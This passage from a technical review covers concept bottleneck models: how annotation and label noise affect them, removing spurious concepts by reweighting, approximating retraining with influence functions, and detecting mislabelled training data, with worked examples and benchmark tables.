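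The number of flips at the concept level is also uncertain, because neither paper states in what fraction of the images the chosen columns were changed. If it was a tenth, about 6,600 annotations were wrong, or 1% of the total. Whatever the fraction, the concept-level results hardly conflict with Park and colleagues' results, because their noise affected all 112 columns and this experiment left about 101 intact.

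#### The consistency of the flips

Even 67,000 flips can do fairly little harm if they are consistent. If Hu and colleagues and Lin and colleagues flipped 10% of the entries in CUB's table of concepts by species, every crow received the same wrong values, and the label predictor could still recognise crows by those values. If they flipped the original annotations before the majority vote, the vote would have removed nearly all the errors. Park and colleagues flipped each annotation separately after the vote, which is the most damaging of the three methods.

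#### A test that would decide

Much of this can be settled without training a model. Hu and colleagues published their code, as did Park and colleagues, so anyone can generate the corrupted dataset and count the annotations that differ from the original. A count near 600 would mean that the noise was over a hundred times rarer than in Park and colleagues' experiment. If the count is near 67,000, one can check whether photographs of the same species share their errors.

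The rest needs a small grid of training runs in a single code base. Models would be trained on clean data, on data with 10% of concept annotations flipped separately, and on data with 10% of class labels changed, each under independent, sequential and joint training. The flipped entries must be identical across the three schemes. If the training scheme is the explanation, switching to joint training should reduce the loss from concept noise from around 16 points to a few points and increase the loss from wrong class labels. If concept noise stays far more harmful under every scheme, the explanation lies in how Hu and colleagues applied the flips. With three random seeds, the grid has 27 runs. Lin and colleagues needed about 86 minutes to retrain on CUB with one graphics card, so the test might take 39 hours.

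Until someone runs that experiment, Park and colleagues' results deserve more weight on how much damage concept noise does, at least under independent training, because they state the rule for each flip, include clean models and report the spread between runs. Lin and colleagues' results are still evidence that wrong class labels are worth removing, and a reason not to assume that such labels are harmless in every CBM.

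### Concepts that are accurate but misleading

A concept column can also cause problems even when every value in it is correct. If most waterbirds in the training photographs stand in front of water, "water" is an accurate concept that helps predict the class, but it can mislead the model when a duck is photographed in a forest. Such a concept is called spurious. Deleting the column would seem to be enough, since the expert knows which one is at fault.

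Enouen and Galhotra (2025), in *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models Through Removal and Retraining*, tested removing spurious concepts from two kinds of concept bottleneck model (CBM) that need no concept annotations. PIP-Net learns 100 to 200 concepts as typical patches of training images. Post-hoc CBM scores each image against 10 to 30 short text descriptions. Six people reviewed the learned concepts and marked the spurious ones. The researchers then compared removing the marked concepts without retraining, with ordinary retraining, and with a new retraining method called CBDebug.

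They measured worst-group accuracy. The test images fall into groups by class and background, and the score is the accuracy on whichever group the model handles worst, such as waterbirds on land. The table gives it in per cent for Waterbirds, which pairs birds with land or water backgrounds, and for MetaShift, another image collection with a known bias:

| Model and dataset | Original | Removal only | Removal and ordinary retraining | CBDebug |
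|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIP-Net, Waterbirds | 71.9 | 74.4 | 72.5 | 79.4 |
| PIP-Net, MetaShift | 52.4 | 55.0 | 53.3 | 57.3 |
| Post-hoc CBM, Waterbirds | 25.8 | 13.9 | 33.2 | 51.9 |
| Post-hoc CBM, MetaShift | 84.5 | 73.9 | 84.4 | 89.3 |

Removal alone helped PIP-Net slightly and seriously harmed Post-hoc CBM. With so few concepts, Post-hoc CBM had probably relied on the background and made little use of the bird, so removing the background concepts left it with little to classify by. Ordinary retraining made up for this, but it beat the original model by more than a point only for Post-hoc CBM on Waterbirds. The training photographs still link waterbirds with water, and the model relearns the link through other concepts. In one case, "water" and "bamboo" rose into the five most important concepts after the expert had removed other background concepts such as "beach" and "forest".

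CBDebug therefore changes the data as well as the concept list. It first uses the original model to score every training image for the concepts that the expert marked. It then trains a small classifier to distinguish the real pairs of class $y_i$ and scores $v_i$ from pairs in which the classes have been shuffled. If $\eta(y_i, v_i)$ is the estimated probability that a pair is a shuffled one, the image receives the weight

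$$u_i = \frac{\eta(y_i, v_i)}{1 - \eta(y_i, v_i)}$$

Shuffling breaks the link between class and background, so the weight is high for combinations that would be more common without the link. Suppose half of the birds are waterbirds and 95% of all birds appear on their usual background. Waterbirds on water make up 47.5% of the real pairs and 25% of the shuffled ones, so their weight is 0.53. Waterbirds on land make up 2.5% of the real pairs and also 25% of the shuffled ones, so their weight is 10, and a photograph of one counts 19 times as much in retraining as a photograph of a waterbird on water.

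Such large weights on a few images can make training unstable, so CBDebug also blends pictures of the unwanted concepts into low-weight images while keeping their class labels, for example by adding bamboo to a waterbird on water. The full method did better than reweighting alone in three of the table's four rows, but with Post-hoc CBM on Waterbirds it reached 51.9%, compared with 55.6% for reweighting alone.

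The 51.9% has a spread of 16 points across the six sessions, so the gain for a particular expert is hard to predict. Enouen and Galhotra also let a language model choose the spurious concepts for Post-hoc CBM. On face photographs from CelebA, CBDebug then raised worst-group accuracy from 8.7% to 51.3%, while average accuracy fell from 76.2% to 68.7%. On skin-lesion images, the area under the curve rose from 0.39 (worse than chance) to 0.58, still too low to be useful in a clinic.

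None of these comparisons includes a model trained on unbiased photographs, so the share of loss recovered is unknown here too. The evidence against deletion alone is still fairly strong for models of this kind, where what each concept represents is not fixed in advance. A CBM with annotated concepts is more constrained, because training $g$ ties each output to its own column. But if birds with hooked beaks mostly appear over water, $g$ can learn to predict "hooked beak" from the water, and deleting a "water" column would not prevent this.

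## Updating a trained model without retraining it

In experiments by Hu et al., retraining took about an hour and a half on CUB and about five hours on OAI. That is manageable for a single clean-up, but burdensome when errors are found a few at a time or when someone wants to know the effect of each of a hundred possible deletions. Hu et al. and Lin et al. therefore use influence functions to estimate the parameters that retraining would produce. This requires only the trained model, the gradients of the affected examples and the curvature of the loss.

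### The influence-function update

Let $\ell_i(\theta)$ be the loss on training example $i$ when the model has parameters $\theta$, and let $\hat\theta$ be the trained parameters. If training has reached a minimum of the total loss, the gradient there is zero:

$$\sum_i \nabla \ell_i(\hat\theta) = 0$$

Deleting example $m$ moves the minimum to some new point $\theta'$, which satisfies the same condition without that example:

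$$\sum_i \nabla \ell_i(\theta') - \nabla \ell_m(\theta') = 0$$

If $\theta'$ is close to $\hat\theta$, each gradient at $\theta'$ is roughly the gradient at $\hat\theta$ plus the curvature times the distance moved. Let $H$ be the Hessian of the total loss, meaning the matrix of its second derivatives at $\hat\theta$, and let $H_m$ be the contribution of example $m$ to it. The condition becomes

$$-\nabla \ell_m(\hat\theta) + (H - H_m)(\theta' - \hat\theta) \approx 0$$

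A single example contributes little to the curvature of a large dataset. The influence function therefore ignores $H_m$:

$$\theta' \approx \hat\theta + H^{-1}\,\nabla \ell_m(\hat\theta)$$

The plus sign makes sense because training pushes the parameters against the gradient of every example. Without example $m$ they move back along it.

A mean shows how large the error can be. The mean of 1, 2, 3 and 10 is the value of $\theta$ that minimises $\sum_i \tfrac12(\theta - x_i)^2$, which is 4. Each number has gradient $\theta - x_i$ and curvature 1, so $H = 4$. The gradient of the 10 at $\theta = 4$ is $-6$, and the formula gives

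$$4 + \frac{-6}{4} = 2.5$$

The mean of 1, 2 and 3 is 2, so the estimate covers only three quarters of the distance.

The whole error comes from the curvature. Three numbers remain after the deletion, so the curvature is 3, and $4 - 6/3$ is exactly 2. Keeping $H_m$ in this way is called a Newton step. Rubinstein and Hopkins (2025) point out in *On the Accuracy of Newton Step and Influence Function Data Attributions* that a Newton step is exact whenever the loss is quadratic. With other losses it has some error, because the curvature also changes between the old and new parameters. Influence functions are still more common because they can reuse one inverse Hessian for any number of deletions, while a Newton step needs a new inverse for each set of deleted points.

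If $k$ of $n$ numbers are deleted and their mean is updated using the old curvature, the update makes a fraction $1 - k/n$ of the true change. With $n = 5,994$, the number of training images in CUB, this fraction is 99.98% for deleting one image, but only 90% for deleting the 599 images that a 10% rate of wrong class labels would affect.

### Editing the two parts of a concept model

A CBM needs two updates, first to $g$ and then to $f$. Changing the training data changes $g$, which shifts its outputs for every image, including those with perfect annotations. Under sequential training, $f$ learns from these outputs. Hu et al. and Lin et al. therefore update $g$, run the new $g$ on the training images, and update $f$ to match. In the formulas below, $\hat g$ and $\hat f$ also stand for the trained parameters, a bar marks an estimate, and $H_g$ and $H_f$ are the two Hessians.

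#### Correcting annotations

Let $S$ be the list of wrong annotations, each an image $i$ and a concept $j$, and let $\tilde c$ be the corrected value. The update takes away the pull of the old value and adds the pull of the new one:

$$\bar g = \hat g - H_g^{-1} \sum_{(i,j)\in S} \Big[ \nabla_g L_{C_j}\big(\hat g_j(x^{(i)}), \tilde c_j^{(i)}\big) - \nabla_g L_{C_j}\big(\hat g_j(x^{(i)}), c_j^{(i)}\big) \Big]$$

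With the standard loss, the gradient with respect to a concept's logit is $p - c$, where $p$ is the estimated probability and $c$ is the label (1 for "present", 0 for "absent"). Correcting the label changes this gradient by 1 when "present" becomes "absent" and by $-1$ in the opposite case. The size of the change doesn't depend on what the model currently predicts, because $p$ cancels when the old gradient is subtracted from the new one.

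The curvature with respect to the logit is $p(1-p)$, which does not contain the annotation. Correcting an annotation in a logistic regression would therefore leave $H$ unchanged and avoid the error that gave 2.5 instead of 2. This is only partly true of a deep network, but it is a reason to expect corrections to be easier to approximate than deletions.

The label predictor then takes one step towards the optimum for its new inputs:

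$$\bar f = \hat f - H_f^{-1} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \nabla_f L_Y\big(\hat f(\bar g(x^{(i)})),\, y^{(i)}\big)$$

The published formula also contains the same sum with the old $\hat g$, but that sum is zero because $\hat f$ is optimal for the old outputs.

#### Dropping a concept

When a concept goes, the retrained $g$ has fewer outputs and $f$ has fewer inputs, so the old and new parameters no longer line up. Hu and colleagues get round this by padding. They keep the dropped concept's row in the last layer of $g$ but fix it at zero, so the network keeps its shape and always outputs 0 for that concept. With $M$ as the set of dropped concepts, the update is

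$$\bar g^* = \hat g - H_{g}^{-1} \sum_{j \notin M} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \nabla_g L_{C_j}\big(\hat g_j(x^{(i)}), c_j^{(i)}\big)$$

Here $H_g$ is the curvature of the loss on the remaining concepts only, so this is a full Newton step. The remaining concepts need an update because they share layers with the dropped ones. If each concept had its own network, the gradients for the remaining concepts would already be zero and the step would change nothing.

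In a linear $f$, an input of 0 adds nothing to any class score, whatever its weight. A padded $f$ therefore gives the same answers as a smaller one without that input, and its update is

$$\bar f^* = \hat f - H_f^{-1} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \nabla_f L_Y\big(\hat f(\bar g^*(x^{(i)})),\, y^{(i)}\big)$$

The last step deletes the zero rows from $g$ and the matching weights from $f$. The padding works as described if $f$ receives logits. If $f$ receives probabilities, a logit of 0 becomes 0.5 and has to be overwritten with 0.

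This is a drastic change for $f$, because an input that used to vary from bird to bird is now 0 for every bird. The assumption that the new optimum lies close to the old one is therefore weakest here.

#### Dropping images

For a set $G$ of deleted images, the update of $g$ is the basic formula with a sum over images and concepts:

$$\bar g = \hat g + H_g^{-1} \sum_{i \in G} \sum_{j=1}^{k} \nabla_g L_{C_j}\big(\hat g_j(x^{(i)}), c_j^{(i)}\big)$$

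Two things change for $f$, because it loses training images and the concept estimates for the others shift. An intermediate predictor $f^*$ accounts for the lost images while the concept estimates stay as they were:

$$f^* = \hat f + H_f^{-1} \sum_{i \in G} \nabla_f L_Y\big(\hat f(\hat g(x^{(i)})),\, y^{(i)}\big)$$

A correction for the shifted estimates follows, summed over the images that remain:

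$$\bar f = f^* - H_{f^*}^{-1} \sum_{i \notin G} \Big[ \nabla_f L_Y\big(f^*(\bar g(x^{(i)})),\, y^{(i)}\big) - \nabla_f L_Y\big(f^*(\hat g(x^{(i)})),\, y^{(i)}\big) \Big]$$

The two papers give different formulas for $f^*$. In the theorem and pseudocode of Hu and colleagues, the term after the plus sign sums the gradients of the remaining images, which moves $f$ in the wrong direction. The gradients of all the images sum to zero at $\hat f$, so the sum over the remaining images is minus the sum over the deleted ones. One can therefore add the gradients of the deleted images or subtract those of the remaining ones.

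In the example of the mean, the gradients of 1, 2 and 3 at 4 add up to 6, and $4 + 6/4$ is 5.5. The estimate has moved towards the deleted 10, as if a second 10 had been added to the data. The proof in the same paper and the theorem of Lin and colleagues both give the sum over deleted images, so this is probably a transcription error. Anyone working from the 2024 pseudocode would need to correct it.

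Lin and colleagues also give the reverse operation, which adds new images by subtracting their gradients instead of adding them. Neither paper has a formula for correcting a class label, but one can be derived by combining the two operations, adding the gradient for the wrong label and subtracting the gradient for the right one. Under sequential training, this edit changes only $f$.

The formulas for $f$ are probably not worth using. Hu and colleagues say that retraining a single linear layer directly takes little compute and is more practical and more accurate. The edit already requires new concept estimates for every training image, and fitting $f$ to them is little extra work. The approximation is mainly useful for $g$.

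### Damping and EK-FAC

Hu and colleagues describe a concept predictor based on ResNet-18, which has about 11 million parameters. Its Hessian would have around 120 trillion entries, too many to store. It may also have no usable inverse. *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* (2025) explains that when a network has more parameters than it needs, its Hessian cannot be inverted because the loss is flat in some directions. Dividing by a curvature near zero produces an enormous step. If training stopped short of a minimum, some curvatures may be negative, and then the step goes in the wrong direction.

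Both CBM papers therefore replace $H$ with $F + \delta I$. The Fisher matrix $F$ consists of products of the training gradients and never has negative curvature. The damping term $\delta I$ adds a small constant $\delta$ to the curvature in every direction. If the gradient is 0.01 and the curvature is 0.0001, the undamped step has length 100, and damping of 0.1 cuts it to about 0.1. If the curvature is 50, the same damping barely changes the step.

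Damping has the same effect as a penalty on large parameters during training, so the formula estimates a slightly different model from the one retraining would give. With $\delta = 1$, the estimate for the mean becomes $4 - 6/5 = 2.8$, even further from 2.

The matrix is so large that it needs another approximation, the eigenvalue-corrected Kronecker-factored approximate curvature (EK-FAC), which ignores interactions between layers. Within a layer, the gradient of a weight is the product of the signal entering the layer and the loss gradient at its output. EK-FAC assumes these two quantities vary independently and stores one matrix for each. A fully connected layer with 512 inputs and 512 outputs has 262,144 weights, so its full block of the curvature matrix would have about 69 billion entries, while the two smaller matrices have 262,144 entries each.

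Together, the small matrices define a set of directions in the layer's parameter space. EK-FAC remeasures the curvature along each direction from the actual gradients, which is the "eigenvalue correction" in its name. Inverting the matrix then means dividing by the curvature plus $\delta$ along each direction.

The correction may matter less than the rest. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) tried it on language models in *Under the Influence*, found no clear improvement and left it out of their main experiments.

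### Speed and fidelity

Hu and colleagues compared full retraining with two versions of the edit, one with EK-FAC and one with the ordinary Hessian. The "no edit" column below comes from Lin and colleagues' complete-data models and shows roughly what an unedited model would score. The other scores are F1 after the edit or retraining.

| Dataset and edit | No edit | Retraining | EK-FAC edit | Hessian edit | Minutes, retraining | Minutes, EK-FAC edit |
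|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OAI, annotations | 0.8801 | 0.8825 | 0.8808 | 0.8639 | 297.77 | 2.36 |
| OAI, one concept | 0.8801 | 0.8448 | 0.8403 | 0.8214 | 258.84 | 2.36 |
| OAI, images | 0.8801 | 0.8811 | 0.8797 | 0.8472 | 319.37 | 2.50 |
| CUB, annotations | 0.7987 | 0.7971 | 0.7963 | 0.7699 | 85.56 | 0.65 |
| CUB, ten concepts | 0.7987 | 0.7811 | 0.7787 | 0.7579 | 87.21 | 0.59 |
| CUB, images | 0.7987 | 0.7838 | 0.7827 | 0.7623 | 86.20 | 0.65 |
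| CelebA, annotations | 0.3830 | 0.3827 | 0.3845 | 0.3561 | 304.71 | 2.49 |
| CelebA, concepts | 0.3830 | 0.3776 | 0.3761 | 0.3609 | 355.85 | 2.48 |
| CelebA, images | 0.3830 | 0.3797 | 0.3748 | 0.3536 | 325.62 | 2.49 |

The edit is 110 to 148 times as fast as retraining. The 2024 paper gives the edit's running time as 22–30% of retraining's in the text, but below 1% in the table. The edit's F1 scores are within 0.005 of retraining's in every row.

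That closeness is weak evidence for the editing method, because the edits were small random changes to correct data, such as deleting 3% of the images, and most of them barely affect the model. After the annotation edits on OAI, the edited model is 0.0017 from the retrained one, while the unedited model is only about 0.0024 away. For image deletion on OAI, the unedited model is slightly closer to the retrained one than the edited model is.

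Dropping a concept is a better test because it changes the score noticeably. The edit reproduces the drop of about 0.035 on OAI to within 0.0045, and the drop of about 0.018 on CUB to within 0.0024. The match is worse on Derm7pt, which Lin and colleagues added, where dropping concepts gave 0.7609 with the edit and 0.7697 with retraining. Small gaps in these tables are also unstable. For annotation edits on CUB, the later paper repeats the retraining score of 0.7971 but reports 0.7918 for the edit instead of 0.7963, which is further from the retraining score than the unedited model's score is.

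Using the ordinary Hessian to apply annotation changes on CUB lowers F1 by almost 0.03, even though these changes should barely have lowered it. Hu and colleagues suspect that the Hessian is close to singular, which makes its inverse unstable. EK-FAC avoids this, but switching to it also introduces the Fisher matrix and damping, so the comparison doesn't show which of the three helps.

Two models can have the same F1 and still disagree about individual images or rely on different concepts. To compare the concepts, Hu and colleagues also removed each CUB concept in turn and ranked all of them by the resulting loss of performance, once with retraining and once with the edit. Nine of the ten most important concepts were the same in both rankings. The edit is most useful for this kind of repeated removal. At the speeds in the table, 112 rounds of retraining take about 163 hours and 112 edits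 take 66 minutes.

Larger edits were also tested on CUB, covering up to 10% of the images or annotations and up to 20 concepts. F1 was generally about 0.0025 lower than with retraining, though some gaps were larger when concepts were removed.

### Repeated edits

Each edit is only approximate, so inaccuracies might build up when a model is edited repeatedly. To test this, Lin and colleagues repeated their corruption experiment on CUB but removed the errors in ten rounds instead of all at once. Each round edited the model from the previous round, and they compared every result with retraining.

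The errors did not build up over the ten rounds. For wrong class labels, the edited model stayed close to the retrained one. When whole concepts were removed, the edited model was visibly worse, but the gap stayed about the same. The paper attributes this gap to the difficulty of removing concepts. The sudden zeros in the input of $f$ would explain it, and if they are the cause, refitting $f$ should close much of the gap.

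Ten small edits may be an easier test than one large edit. Suppose that 10 of 100 numbers are identical outliers and the goal is to find the mean of the other 90. Removing all ten in one step with the original curvature moves the estimate 90% of the way to that mean. Removing them one at a time moves it 94% of the way, because each step uses a gradient from the latest estimate, and also updating the curvature at each step raises this to 99%. Someone with a long list of errors to remove would probably get a more accurate result by splitting it into batches.

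### Traces of the removed images

If an edit removes an image's influence, nobody should be able to tell from the model that the image was once in the training set. A membership inference attack tries to identify training images by using the fact that models tend to be more confident about images they have trained on. Hu and colleagues used a score that compares how likely the model's output would be if it had trained on the image with how likely it would be if it had not. A higher score means the image is more likely to have been in the training set.

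They took 200 training images and 200 test images from CUB, and removed the 200 training images with the edit:

| Images | Mean score |
|---|---|
| Training images, before removal | 0.0635 |
| The same images, after removal | 0.0521 |
| Test images | 0.0495 |

The edit closes about 81% of the gap. The paper reports no margin of error, so the remaining 19% could be a trace of the removed images or chance variation between two samples of 200. Attacking a model retrained without the 200 images would have shown which. A few images could also remain easy to identify without changing the mean much. Badly mislabelled images are likely candidates, because the network had to memorise them individually.

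Privacy law may require more than a low average error. Certified removal adds random noise to the edited parameters so that nobody can reliably distinguish the result from a retrained model. A less accurate approximation needs more noise to hide its error. *Certified Data Removal Under High-dimensional Settings* (2025) argues that even a full Newton step is not accurate enough for certified removal in high dimensions, and tests adding a second step.

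### Where the estimates fail

One would expect a trace if the edit undershoots, as it did with the mean. In *Rescaled Influence Functions*, Rubinstein and Hopkins (2025) removed between 0.1% and 5% of the training examples from logistic regressions on images, sound and text, refitted the models, and compared the actual change with the influence function's estimate. Here too, the estimate was typically too small. It was accurate when examples greatly outnumbered features or when a strong penalty kept the parameters small. A concept predictor with 11 million parameters and 5,994 training images is very far from meeting the first condition.

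In one test that resembles a labelling error, they added a single mislabelled image to the training set of a classifier for trucks and automobiles, then estimated how removing it would change the prediction for that same image. The influence function again tended to underestimate the change, because an unusual example contributes more than its share to the curvature and the formula ignores that contribution.

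To correct this, they calculate each example's effect using the curvature that would remain without it, then add up the effects. For the four numbers, this gives the correct mean of 2 after removing the 10. It still ignores how deletions interact. After removing the 3 as well, the true mean is 1.5, but the rescaled estimate is 2.33 and the ordinary one is 2.75. In their experiments, the rescaled estimates were close to the actual changes and took almost no extra computation. Nobody seems to have tried them on a CBM.

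Large removals are also harder because the error can grow faster than the number of deleted examples. In their paper on Newton steps, Rubinstein and Hopkins derive that, in a simple logistic regression, the error for the least favourable sets of $k$ examples eventually grows with $k^2$, so deleting twice as many examples can make the error four times as large. The error is smaller for random sets because their effects partly cancel out. Annotation errors that all point the same way are more like the least favourable sets, and the tests with random deletions would not reveal the problem.

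Hu and colleagues prove a limit on the error of the edited $g$, but they assume a convex loss (one with a single valley), which a deep network does not have. The proof also adds the inverse curvatures of the Newton step and the edit where it should subtract one from the other. The resulting limit is still valid but too loose to show that editing helps, because the same argument gives a tighter limit for leaving the model unedited.

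The derivation assumes a zero gradient, which may not hold in deep networks because developers often stop training early to prevent memorisation. If the fit to the four numbers had stopped at 4.4 instead of 4, the formula would give $4.4 - 5.6/4 = 3.0$ after removing the 10. *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* (2025) names this as one of two large sources of error. The other is that the formula estimates a new minimum near the old parameters, whereas retraining starts afresh and may end up somewhere else. According to *Influence Functions for Edge Edits in Non-Convex Graph Neural Networks* (2025), the random starting point can affect the retrained parameters more than the deleted data does. Two retrained models can then differ by more than the change the edit is meant to reproduce, which is another reason to compare test scores over several runs instead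 of parameters.

In an earlier study summarised in *IMU* (2025), influence estimates often failed to predict the effect of retraining, and their accuracy depended heavily on the network's architecture, depth, width and regularisation. Good results with one concept predictor therefore may not carry over to another.

More recent evidence from language models is mixed. Sindlinger and colleagues trained pairs of small models, one on a full set of texts and one without the sentences that contained a particular fact or grammatical construction. They checked whether influence functions identified the omitted sentences as the source of what the full model had learned. The top-ranked sentences were relevant on average but did not always contain the fact or construction. The study tested how well influence functions rank examples, not how well they edit parameters, but both uses rely on the same gradients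 and approximate curvature.

The CBM experiments also omit an obvious alternative, which is to keep the trained parameters and continue ordinary training for a few passes over the corrected data. This requires no Hessian, damping or assumption that the gradient is zero. It would take longer than an edit but far less time than retraining from scratch. It might not completely erase a memorised label, but judging by the membership test, the edit doesn't either.

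## Finding the corrupted samples

Deleting, correcting and editing all require a list of wrong entries, which nobody has outside an experiment. Most detection methods score every training sample by how badly its label seems to fit and flag those above a threshold. Precision is the share of flagged samples that are wrong, and recall is the share of wrong samples that the method flags.

### Why many flags are false

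Suppose that 5% of the labels on 10,000 images are wrong. A detector flags 90% of the wrong labels and only 5% of the correct ones:

| | Wrong label | Correct label | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 450 | 475 | 925 |
| Not flagged | 50 | 9,025 | 9,075 |

More than half of the flags are false, because there are 19 times as many correct labels as wrong ones. With noise rate $\rho$, recall $R$ and a share $F$ of correct labels flagged, the precision is

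$$P = \frac{\rho R}{\rho R + (1-\rho)F}$$

The same detector has a precision of 82% at 20% noise, 49% at 5% and 15% at 1%. To reach 90% precision at 5% noise, it could flag only about 0.5% of the correct labels.

False flags only waste time if a person checks each one, and checking 925 examples is far less work than checking 10,000. But a program that deletes everything flagged removes 475 correct examples along with 450 wrong ones. The problem is worse for concept annotations because there are so many of them. If 1% of the 671,328 annotations in CUB's training set were wrong, this detector would correctly flag about 6,000 and wrongly flag about 33,000.

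### Disagreement among classifiers

In *Identifying Mislabeled Training Data*, Brodley and Friedl (1999) describe an early method that checks each label with classifiers that were not trained on it. They split the training data into four parts, train three different classifiers on three of the parts, and use them to classify the fourth. They repeat this until every example has three predictions. An example's score is the number of classifiers that disagree with its recorded label. A majority filter discards examples with a score of at least two, and a consensus filter discards only those with a score of three.

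They tested this on five datasets, adding errors only between classes that experts said people confuse. One dataset uses satellite measurements to name the land cover at 3,398 places, of which 3,063 were in each training set. The averages over ten runs were:

| Labels corrupted | Filter | Discarded | Corrupted among them | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 106 | majority | 569 | 101 | 18% | 95% |
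| 106 | consensus | 266 | 92 | 35% | 86% |
| 900 | majority | 1,195 | 568 | 48% | 63% |
| 900 | consensus | 525 | 304 | 58% | 34% |

The true precision may be higher, because some of the original labels were probably wrong too and count here as correct.

Requiring all three classifiers to disagree with a label before flagging it prevents fewer false flags than it would if their mistakes were independent. The nearest-neighbour classifier alone, which copies the label of the most similar training example, flagged 18% of the correct labels in the first experiment. Three independent classifiers with that error rate would all flag the same correct label only 0.6% of the time. The consensus filter wrongly flagged 6%, so the classifiers must often have failed on the same examples. These are probably unusual but correct examples, which Brodley and Friedl call exceptions.

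The method fails when the classifiers can't learn a class. In a dataset on bush fires in Australia, 972 of 3,453 training days had a fire, graded by severity. Even with no errors added, the majority filter kept an average of 49 of those fire days. The weather measurements may not have been enough to tell the grades apart, or the grades themselves may have been too subjective.

### Loss and margin

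High training loss is the simplest score. It needs one model and no cross-validation:

$$S_i = -\log p_i(\tilde y_i)$$

where $p_i(\tilde y_i)$ is the probability that the model gives to the recorded label. There is no natural threshold, so one usually flags a fixed share of the examples, starting with the highest losses. The score fails once the model has memorised the wrong labels, because their loss is then as low as that of correct ones.

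The margin compares the recorded class with its strongest rival. If $z_{ik}$ is the model's raw score for class $k$ on image $i$, the margin is

$$M_i = \max_{k \ne \tilde y_i} z_{ik} - z_{i\tilde y_i}$$

A positive value means the model scores another class higher than the labelled one. Averaging the value over all passes through the data (epochs) keeps evidence from early in training, before the model memorised the label.

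Take a photograph of a crow with the label "raven", and suppose that a third class, grackle, always gets a raw score of 0. The model's scores might develop like this:

| Epoch | Crow | Raven | Loss on "raven" | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3.0 | 1.0 | 2.17 | 2.0 |
| 10 | 4.0 | 1.0 | 3.07 | 3.0 |
| 20 | 3.0 | 3.5 | 0.49 | −0.5 |
| 40 | 1.0 | 4.0 | 0.07 | −3.0 |

At epoch 40, the loss alone doesn't reveal that the crow is mislabelled. Its average margin is still 0.4, whereas a correctly labelled raven that the model recognised early might average −4, so a threshold of zero on the average margin flags the crow.

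A variant averages the probabilities instead of the raw scores. In this example, the average is 0.55 for crow and 0.43 for raven. The margin between their logarithms is 0.25, so the variant also flags the photograph.

Both averages need records from the whole training run. They also fail in a class where wrong labels outnumber correct ones, because the model then learns the wrong labels first.

### Confident learning

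Confident learning estimates which classes people mislabel as which others. It normally uses cross-validated probabilities, as in Brodley and Friedl's method, but sets a separate threshold for each class. The threshold for "crow" is the average probability of "crow" that the model gives to images labelled "crow", so a class that is harder to predict gets a lower threshold.

Suppose the thresholds are 0.65 for crow and 0.55 for raven, and a model that wasn't trained on the mislabelled photograph gives it a probability of 0.70 for crow and 0.25 for raven. Only crow passes its threshold, so the photograph counts as one example labelled "raven" that is confidently a crow, and the simplest version of the method flags it. If the probabilities were 0.60 and 0.35, neither class would pass its threshold and the method would not flag it, even though the model still gives crow the higher probability.

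Other versions use these counts to estimate how many labels are wrong. Suppose that 30 photographs have the label "raven", of which 20 are confidently ravens, 4 are confidently crows and 6 pass no threshold. The estimated number of crows among them is

$$30 \times \frac{4}{20+4} = 5$$

The method then flags the five photographs for which the crow probability exceeds the raven probability by the most.

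This works badly if the model is poor, because its probabilities then carry little information about the true class. It can also flag correct labels when there are many similar classes. In *Find, Count and Fix Wrong Labels from a Trained Model*, Li, Fan and colleagues (2026) found that it flagged 4.6% of the labels in a clean dataset with 100 classes.

### Influence on held-out loss

A different approach is to ask whether the model would do better without the example. Removing example $i$ moves the parameters by roughly $H^{-1}\nabla \ell_i$, so it changes the loss $L_V$ on a held-out set by roughly

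$$S_i = \nabla L_V(\hat\theta)^{\top} H^{-1}\, \nabla \ell_i(\hat\theta)$$

A negative score means the held-out loss would fall. One can flag every example with a negative score or only the most negative ones.

The score can be negative for a correct but unusual example. It also depends on the held-out labels, so if the same annotators made the same mistakes there, removing a correct label can look like an improvement. Memorisation also reduces the estimated influence, because the size of the gradient of the crow's loss with respect to the raven score falls from 0.95 at epoch 10 to 0.06 at epoch 40.

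Li and colleagues tested self-influence, which measures an example's effect on its own loss, in a simplified form that omits the Hessian. They did not test influence on held-out loss. On photographs with many human labelling errors, the AUC (here the probability that a wrong label gets a higher score than a correct one) was 0.75 for self-influence and 0.76 for the ordinary loss on one network. Summing self-influence over five models saved during training raised its AUC to 0.93.

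### A benchmark of 25 detectors

Results from different papers are hard to compare because each paper uses its own threshold. *Benchmarking noisy label detection methods* (Pickler, Kamassury and Silva, 2025) had every method flag exactly as many examples as there were wrong labels, then measured the share of wrong labels each method missed. This makes precision and recall equal, so if a method misses 30% of the wrong labels, 30% of the examples it flags are correctly labeled.

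They tested 25 versions of loss, margin, confident learning and related methods in 17 settings. Seven used tables of numbers with random errors. Six used CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100, collections of small photographs in 10 or 100 classes, with artificial errors that either spread over all classes or went to one fixed wrong class. The other four had real errors and used CIFAR-10N, which adds human labels to the CIFAR-10 photographs, and Clothing1M and Food-101N, which contain pictures from the web. The table gives the percentage of wrong labels missed. The confident-learning column shows the best of three cross-validated versions in each row, which favours that method slightly.

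| Dataset and errors | Noise rate | Final loss | Average margin | Margin of average probabilities | Cross-validated disagreement | Confident learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, random | 20% | 9.0 | 7.1 | 7.2 | 9.3 | 9.3 |
| CIFAR-10, one wrong class | 20% | 13.3 | 8.3 | 6.1 | 33.1 | 23.1 |
| CIFAR-100, one wrong class | 20% | 49.3 | 22.2 | 17.7 | 63.1 | 37.7 |
| CIFAR-10N, aggregated labels | 9% | 33.9 | 23.9 | 23.4 | 29.5 | 37.4 |
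| CIFAR-10N, worst labels | 40% | 15.8 | 13.1 | 12.6 | 16.9 | 16.5 |
| Clothing1M | 38% | 32.3 | 29.1 | 28.4 | 33.1 | 38.3 |
| Food-101N | 19% | 43.8 | 37.7 | 35.1 | 44.5 | 44.7 |

The margin of average probabilities, which Pickler and colleagues had not found in earlier work, was the most reliable of the 25 versions. It did best on three of the four datasets with real errors, where it missed between 3 and 10 percentage points fewer errors than the final loss. It beat the plain average margin by less than one percentage point on those three. On Food-101N, the loss of the average probabilities did better, missing 33.1% of the errors.

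Cross-validation, the part of confident learning that takes the most compute, often didn't help find corrupted samples. On CIFAR-10 with one wrong class, computing the average margin from cross-validated models raised the share of corrupted samples missed from 8.3% to 18.7%. Each of those models has less training data, and scores from different models may not be comparable.

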